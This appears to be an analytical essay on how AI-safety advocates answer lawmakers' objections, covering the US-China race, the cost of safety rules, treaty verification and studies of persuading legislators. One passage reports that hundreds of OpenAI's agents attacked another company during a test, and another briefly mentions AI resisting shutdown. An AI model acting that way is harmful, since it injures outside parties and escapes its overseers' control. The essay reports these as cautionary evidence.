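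That is a strong reason not to trust Beijing, but a weaker reason to race. The best Chinese models are now only some months behind the American ones. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...*, November 2026). Mahnken himself called China "a fast follower". To the extent that Chinese companies learn from American models, American progress speeds them up, and an American slowdown would slow but not stop them. However, the narrow gap also supports the hawk's case, because it leaves little time to spend on safety. A large lead is also dangerous because, as thezvi notes, a country that expects to lose everything might attack first.

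Beall gave the committee a way to hold both concerns by distinguishing two races. One is the familiar contest for commercial and military advantage, which Beall wants America to win. The other is the race towards superintelligence, which Beall called "humanity against time". Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* reports that Representative Jill Tokuda then asked whether China or Russia "may lose control over their own advanced systems". That question suits a lawmaker who distrusts Beijing, because distrust of Chinese developers is a reason to worry more about their accidents.

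### What safety rules would cost

The blogger Scott Alexander estimates the cost of modest rules, such as California's SB 53, in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. These rules make the largest companies publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties.

Two nonprofits that run similar tests spend roughly $5 million and $15 million a year, so Alexander allowed $25 million for a company. He forecast that training GPT-6 would cost $25–75 billion, so the tests would be at most a thousandth of the total. People at AI companies thought that staff, complexity and delay would raise the real figure to about 1%. Alexander added another 1% for likely later requirements, such as outside audits and chips that report their location. If America starts with ten times China's computing power, it can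 then train a model about 9.8 times as large as China's (10 ÷ 1.02).

The loss can also be measured in time. Alexander equates a tenfold advantage in computing power with one to two years. On that scale, 2% amounts to log₁₀(1.02), or 0.0086, of one to two years, which is three to six days. If Alexander is wrong by a factor of ten and the rules add 20%, the loss is one to two months.

A delay of a few days is acceptable even now that the American lead is only some months, but a delay of one to two months might not be. Some current proposals also go further than SB 53. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If only American companies waited, that could use up much of their lead. A ban on superintelligence would use up even more. Alexander's figure is a good answer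 to a lawmaker who fears testing and disclosure rules, but briefers shouldn't use it to defend a ban.

Chip exports affect America's lead far more. Alexander cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that America would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 without smuggling, and 10 times as much if smuggling continued. Direct sales of advanced chips to China could reduce that ratio to about two. Some safety measures would even protect the lead. SB 53 requires companies to report how they secure their models against theft, and location tags on chips would make smuggling harder. Alexander concedes that rules for the many businesses that use AI, like Colorado's yearly impact assessments, could do more harm, since China is strongest at putting AI to use.

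### Do the treaty comparisons hold?

The *Meeting Cheat Sheet* cites the START nuclear treaty and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer as past agreements between rivals. Bengio says that for such a treaty to work, the parties need a common interest and each must be able to check that the others comply.

START is the better comparison for someone who distrusts China, because Washington signed it in 1991 with a government it did not trust. The two sides used satellites and inspectors to count each other's missiles. AI is harder to check, since software is easy to change and hide. The chips that train the largest models are easier to track because few companies can make them, and Bengio describes proposals for chips that would run only approved code. But controls on chips would fail if better methods greatly reduced the computing power that training needs. START could also survive a little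 cheating, because a few hidden warheads would hardly matter among thousands, whereas one hidden project that reached superintelligence might matter more than anything else an AI treaty covered.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chemicals that destroy ozone, and scientists have caught cheating on it. In 2018 they noticed that emissions of a banned gas, CFC-11, had risen, and they traced much of the increase to eastern China, after which emissions fell. But they could detect the gas in the atmosphere, and a secret training run could not be detected that way. Manufacturers also had substitutes for the banned chemicals, whereas superintelligence has no obvious substitute, and companies expect it to be worth far more than refrigerants ever were. A narrow limit that left ordinary AI products alone would reduce this problem but not remove it.

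An opponent may bring up the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union, which did not yet have the bomb, suspected that the plan would preserve America's advantage and rejected it. Beijing now has a similar suspicion. The successful treaties show that enemies can make verified agreements, but nobody can yet verify an agreement on AI well enough. For now, a briefer can make a stronger case for developing ways to verify one than for signing one at once.

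### When "mutual" sounds like "unilateral"

In Scott Alexander's satirical dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, published on Astral Codex Ten, a supporter of a pause proposes an agreement with China that both sides could enforce. The opponent answers that America can't pause unilaterally, and repeats this when the supporter asks whether the real worry is that China would refuse, that it would cheat, or that people would lose the benefits of AI. Alexander quotes PauseAI and two prominent advocates, Eliezer Yudkowsky and David Krueger, all rejecting a unilateral pause.

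*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Trump said people who wanted "brakes" on AI meant to "stop our progress" because America was ahead of China. This is a caricature of his opponents, but it reflects a real misunderstanding.

Advocates are partly responsible for this confusion. The cheat sheet lists a ban on superintelligence under national security powers and an international treaty as separate requests, so a lawmaker who hears about the ban will reasonably assume it is unilateral. The word "superintelligence" adds to the confusion. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, so a ban on superintelligence may now sound like a ban on all AI.

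Briefers who want a mutual limit should make it a single request and begin with the condition:

> "We would agree to a deal only if China stops too and we can check that it has. The deal would cover only AI that could outthink all of us, not the AI people use today."

Representative Seth Moulton took a similar position at the hearing, insisting that "we have to win this race" while asking for an agreement like the Geneva Conventions to limit extreme uses of AI. Mahnken replied that the world was still "so far from that".

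### Who promoted the race story?

Some critics think the objection is largely industry lobbying. In a text included in a House hearing record, AI Now Institute (2025) accused industry interests of having "cynically promoted" the race as an argument against antitrust enforcement. Transformer gives the example of Mark Zuckerberg, who warned senators about Chinese competitors in 2018 while facing questions over a privacy scandal. It also cites a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which claimed that a Californian safety bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

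The examples show that companies found the story useful, but they don't show that it is false. Transformer grants that some of the story's advocates are sincere. It also describes how people worried about AGI, including Amodei, used the race to argue for export controls, so the story has been useful to supporters of regulation too. Briefers have another reason to leave motives out of a meeting. They often begin by citing the heads of AI companies on extinction risk, so they can't easily dismiss the same people as self-interested on China.

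### An answer in one minute

For a lawmaker who distrusts China:

> "I don't trust Beijing either, and I'm not asking you to. Some Chinese companies want superintelligence, and they're only months behind us. Our security agencies say they're copying our models. We should stop the chip smuggling and make our labs harder to steal from. Basic safety rules needn't lose us the lead. By one estimate, they would slow us down by a few days. But if anyone builds an AI they can't control, it won't stay on their side of the border, and I don't want to depend on the Communist Party to prevent that accident. We didn't trust the Soviets, so we sent inspectors to count their missiles. We can't check AI that well yet. I'm asking you to fund the tools to do it, and then to support a deal in which both countries stop short of superintelligence, which we would sign only if we could verify it."

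## Do prepared answers persuade lawmakers?

Nobody seems to have tested prepared answers by giving them to some lawmakers and not others. The closest evidence is ControlAI's record of signatures, followed by experiments with politicians on other subjects. Tests on the public provide only indirect evidence.

### ControlAI's signatures

ControlAI asks the UK lawmakers it briefs to sign a public statement. By May 2025, about one in three of the lawmakers García Martínez had met had signed. By 5 May 2026, 125 lawmakers had signed. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures. lgonza and a co-writer put the sign-up rate at 48.5%, counting only lawmakers who had not backed the campaign before their meeting.

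Many of the 125 probably signed without being persuaded in a briefing. ControlAI had held just over 160 meetings, so a rate of 48.5% accounts for only about 78 signatures. The rate leaves out lawmakers who signed by email or before the meeting began, and there may have been dozens of them. The rise from a third to nearly a half is also hard to interpret. The pitch may have improved, but AI was also in the news more, and lawmakers approached in 2026 could see that many colleagues had already signed.

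To judge whether 125 is a lot, lgonza and the co-writer compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. They considered the charity Results UK the most similar in structure, but it counts members of parliamentary groups built up over 40 years, not signatures. The table shows three of the campaigns that collected lawmakers' signatures, with monthly rates calculated from their totals:

| Campaign | Signatures | Time | Per month |
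|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | 7.8 |
| People's Pledge (for an EU referendum) | 87 MPs | about 12 months | 7.3 |
| Zero Hour (for a climate and nature bill) | 246 parliamentarians | about 5.5 years | 3.7 |
| The Big Ask (for a climate change law) | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 9.8 |

ControlAI does well in this comparison, even though it had only about three staff working on Parliament and few lawmakers knew its subject. The People's Pledge started with 61% of the public already on its side. But ControlAI's total includes peers and members of devolved legislatures. Counting only MPs, ControlAI gained about three a month and the People's Pledge about seven. The Big Ask asked MPs only to add their names to a parliamentary motion, which is easy, but the campaign ended with an Act of Parliament.

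The comparison comes from two people close to the campaign. They disclose that they belong to a group that ControlAI staff helped to found and that ControlAI could comment on their draft. They also chose the comparators. A larger problem is that the figures have no control group. The 48.5% rate also covers only lawmakers who agreed to a meeting, who may have been more open to the message than those who ignored the invitation.

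Signing a statement is also much less of a commitment than voting for a measure. Eleven MPs co-sponsored amendment NC12, but it was never put to a vote. Most signatories are backbenchers, while the AI industry concentrates on ministers. lgonza and the co-writer count at least 530 ministerial meetings for the industry between late 2024 and the end of 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI.

Even if the briefings caused every signature, that wouldn't show how much the rebuttals contributed. In a 45-minute briefing, a lawmaker may also see a list of famous names, a poll and press cuttings, and then get a direct request from a pleasant visitor. Some lawmakers raise no objections. To isolate the effect of the rebuttals, ControlAI would have to randomly assign briefers to use prepared answers or improvise. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in sign-ups from 48.5% to 58.5%, it would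 need about 390 lawmakers in each group, far more than it has met in the UK.

### Field experiments with legislators

*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes a field experiment from late 2021. The two political scientists worked with an AI think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States, randomly assigning which version each legislator received. Some emails told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others gave expert information with a fact sheet, and a control group received only background on the think tank. The emails also differed in whether they stressed technological competition or ethics.

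Legislators who received a story engaged 34% more than the control group, and those who received expert information 28% more, according to the journal article *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*. The two approaches did about equally well, as did the economic and ethical framings, and party made no difference. The researchers measured engagement by clicks on links and registration for or attendance at a webinar, so the results don't show whether legislators changed their minds. They do suggest that a true story is worth including in a briefer's answer, though it won't necessarily persuade lawmakers.

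*Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer, 2018) came closer to measuring persuasion. It reports an experiment in an unnamed southern state legislature, where Adam Zelizer was an unpaid intern for a caucus on veterans' affairs. Zelizer randomly picked four of 16 pending veterans' affairs bills for each of 76 legislators, and a briefer went through them one-on-one, with a one-page report on each. Legislators cosponsored 13.5% of the bills they were briefed on and 8.1% of the others.

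In an interview for Grossmann's *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (2022), Zelizer estimated that it took about 20 briefings to gain one extra cosponsor. Each meeting covered four bills, so that is roughly one extra cosponsorship for every five meetings. When Zelizer repeated the experiment a year later, about three officemates followed for every five legislators persuaded directly. ControlAI's later signatories may have followed their colleagues in the same way.

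The briefings worked mainly on legislators who already tended to support the sponsor's bills. Those unlikely to support a bill stayed unconvinced. Zelizer notes in the journal version, *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (2018), that better information therefore widened the gap between the two groups. One bill had a serious drafting error, and legislators told about it were 17 percentage points less likely to vote for the bill. This is a single case, picked out afterwards, but it suggests that legislators were responding to the content of the briefings, not just being polite to the intern.

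Zelizer warns against applying these results to contested issues, and AI is more contested than help for veterans. None of the legislature's 579 registered lobbyists represented veterans' groups, and nobody was visiting the same offices to argue the other side, whereas AI companies do. Party loyalty may also become an obstacle. Early American AI policy looked bipartisan, but in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Schiff asks whether it will stay that way.

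### When the facts are unwelcome

Lawmakers are harder to persuade with a rebuttal than with briefings like Zelizer's, because a rebuttal contradicts something they have just said. *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues, 2017) tested how 954 Danish city councillors handle unwelcome facts. The councillors saw made-up figures for parent satisfaction at two schools. At one, 107 parents were satisfied and 32 dissatisfied, and at the other, 47 were satisfied and 9 dissatisfied. The second school did better, with 84% satisfied against 77%, but the councillors had to work out the percentages to see this.

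When the schools were called A and B, about three quarters of the councillors got the answer right, whatever their politics. The researchers then labelled one school public and the other private, and ran a similar test with road maintenance. Councillors whose views on privatisation matched the figures were right 84 to 98% of the time, compared with 38 to 61% for those whose views conflicted most with the figures.

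Baekgaard and colleagues expected more evidence to reduce this bias. In a further experiment, they gave councillors one, three or five sets of figures that all pointed the same way. The bias seemed to grow instead, although the increase was statistically significant in only one comparison. Two of the researchers, Dahlmann and Petersen, still think evidence works in the long run. In *Politicians reject evidence that conflicts with their beliefs*, they argue that few politicians can stay credible while denying clear evidence year after year. The experiment did not test this claim.

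Danish councillors have argued about privatisation for decades, but few lawmakers have a settled view on whether an AI system would resist being switched off. The bias should therefore be weaker for "just turn it off" than for "regulation stifles innovation", which draws on a lawmaker's general view of government. If so, when a lawmaker resists the answer to the innovation objection, a briefer will gain little by adding a fourth and fifth example.

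Many studies have also tested whether speakers should bring up objections at all. *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (O'Keefe, 2002) reviews this research and compares messages that raise an objection and refute it with messages that ignore it. Across 42 studies, refuting the objection was slightly more persuasive, with a correlation of 0.08. If half of all listeners are persuaded overall, that corresponds to 54% with the refutation and 46% without. Raising an objection and leaving it unanswered was slightly less persuasive than ignoring it (a correlation of −0.05 across 65 studies).

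These studies mostly concern prepared messages, in which the speaker could have left the objection out. A briefer can't do that once a lawmaker has said "China will build it anyway." The results are more useful for deciding which objections to raise unprompted. They also suggest that calling an objection "fair" without answering it may do more harm than never mentioning it.

Perfecting the wording probably won't help much either. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, looked at 1,149 studies of 30 choices about how to present a message, such as whether to use stories or plain information. The typical difference in persuasiveness was a correlation of about 0.10, and the form that was better on average could easily do worse the next time it was tested. Two versions of a good answer may still both persuade, even if neither does much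 better than the other.

### Company heads and "CEOs are hyping"

The list of people who signed the CAIS statement, which García Martínez uses as an appeal to authority, can impress lawmakers. One parliamentarian reading it remarked that even Bill Gates had signed. But some lawmakers reply that company heads are hyping AI to attract investment.

Tests on the American public suggest that this suspicion matters. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious ran focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who turned a dial to show their reaction to a message as they heard it. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as a reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives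 did not.

In the August script, Engagious replaced the three men with the story of the attack on Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of it, many were horrified, and the catastrophic risks now seemed plausible to them. The story may well have caused the change, but the test can't show that, because participants were not randomly assigned to the two scripts and the August version differed in other ways, such as including an acknowledgment that the danger sounds like science fiction. The summary gives no dial scores.

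The July script also named only company heads. Conservatives might have had more trust in Geoffrey Hinton or Yoshua Bengio, who have less to gain. In Britain, the Conservative MP Sir Desmond Swayne signed ControlAI's statement, which begins by citing Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads. O'Keefe's review found that naming sources makes a message slightly more persuasive, but those studies mostly used sources that the audience was likely to respect.

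García Martínez answers the hype objection by pointing to people without the same motive. Hinton left Google to speak about the risks, and some employees of AI companies were prepared to give up millions of dollars in shares to do so. This is a good answer to the charge of insincerity. It doesn't show that any of these people are right, and a lawmaker who distrusts the whole industry may not trust its former employees either. An event that outsiders have examined is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives:

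> "Some of them may be hyping it, so let's leave them out. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked another company during a test, and an outside team has investigated it. That shows a leading company lost control of what its agents were doing, though it doesn't prove AI could wipe us out. Geoffrey Hinton, who isn't selling anything, left Google to warn about where this could lead."

### Does the word "extinction" help?

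In the largest of these message tests, reported in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), 1,063 Americans compared 18 messages on six themes in October 2025. Each person saw fifteen sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs came first, and those about children also did well. Messages about existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most groups.

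Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers they can't relate to their own lives. The message test didn't cover these explanations. It also produced only a ranking, so a message that came last of six could still persuade people.

ControlAI has nevertheless collected 125 signatures for a statement containing the word "extinction". Lawmakers may be willing to sign partly because the statement reports that Nobel laureates and others have called extinction risk a global priority, so signing doesn't require them to predict anything themselves. The statement then calls for the government to keep an existing promise to regulate the most powerful systems. Time probably helps too, since a briefer has 45 minutes to explain the risk, while the people in the survey were given one sentence. Nearly half of the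 Westminster signatories are peers, who never have to defend the word to voters.

None of this shows that the word "extinction" won the signatures, because ControlAI didn't offer other lawmakers a version without it. Such a version might have attracted 200 signatures. Engagious found that people supported all six policies it tested, including incident reporting and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A briefer who wants only those policies could leave extinction out, but one who wants a ban on superintelligence needs to mention it, because job losses and harm to children don't explain why nobody should build superintelligence.

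People who hear the argument at length sometimes change their minds. In March 2026, Kestin and Soares surveyed their audience at Harvard before and after an hour of talk, discussion and questions. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, the average estimate of the risk rose by 12 percentage points, and nobody lowered their estimate. Among ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and nobody raised theirs.

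Soares was the speaker and a co-author of the study. The audience had chosen to come, and its median estimate was already around 50%. Some may also have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted. Still, the pattern matters for briefers because most lawmakers know as little about AI as the newcomers did. They may be the easiest to persuade and the least able to notice a bad argument. In a single evening, the newcomers' confidence in their estimates rose more than anyone else's.

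### Persuasion and truth

In 2022 the AI Safety Arguments Competition offered prizes for short arguments that AI safety matters, intended for audiences that included policymakers. It drew more than 800 entries, and the organisers published about a tenth of them. They didn't rank these by their effect on readers, so a briefer can't tell from the collection which arguments persuade people.

Critics objected that the competition rewarded arguments for being convincing rather than true. It also paid for arguments on only one side, so the collection would give readers a lopsided view even if every winning entry were accurate.

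One reply is that an argument can be both true and convincing, so organisers can discard the false ones before judging the rest. O'Keefe's review gives this some support, finding that messages were slightly more persuasive when they stated their conclusion openly, named their sources and spelled out their reasoning. These honest habits therefore don't seem to make a speaker much less persuasive. But the review also found that good arguments have a bigger advantage over bad ones when the audience examines them closely, which lawmakers rarely have time to do. The false claim that even the lowest expert estimate is 10% is short and memorable, and it ended up on a sheet for congressional meetings.

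Another reply is that lawmakers will hear short arguments anyway, including from companies that oppose regulation, so careful people should write some of them. That is a good reason to write short answers, but it doesn't justify paying for only one side. A competition could easily offer a prize for the best objection as well.

Andrew Ng criticised message testing on similar grounds in 2026. The criticism is weakest when campaigners test different wordings of something they believe and would say anyway, and stronger when they use the results to choose what to talk about. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that AI could cause human extinction, but recommend mobilising people around jobs and children, partly to create demand for measures against extinction risk. Engagious planned its script to win trust by discussing current harms, then use that trust to introduce catastrophic ones.

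Both organisations can be defended, since the current harms are real and neither hid its strategy. Starting with what people already know is also a normal way to teach. But if a briefer talks to a lawmaker only about children's safety and then asks for a ban on superintelligence, the lawmaker would be agreeing without hearing the main reason for the ban, and could reasonably feel misled on finding out. A briefer can begin with children or jobs, but if the reason for the request is the risk of extinction, the briefer should say so before making it.
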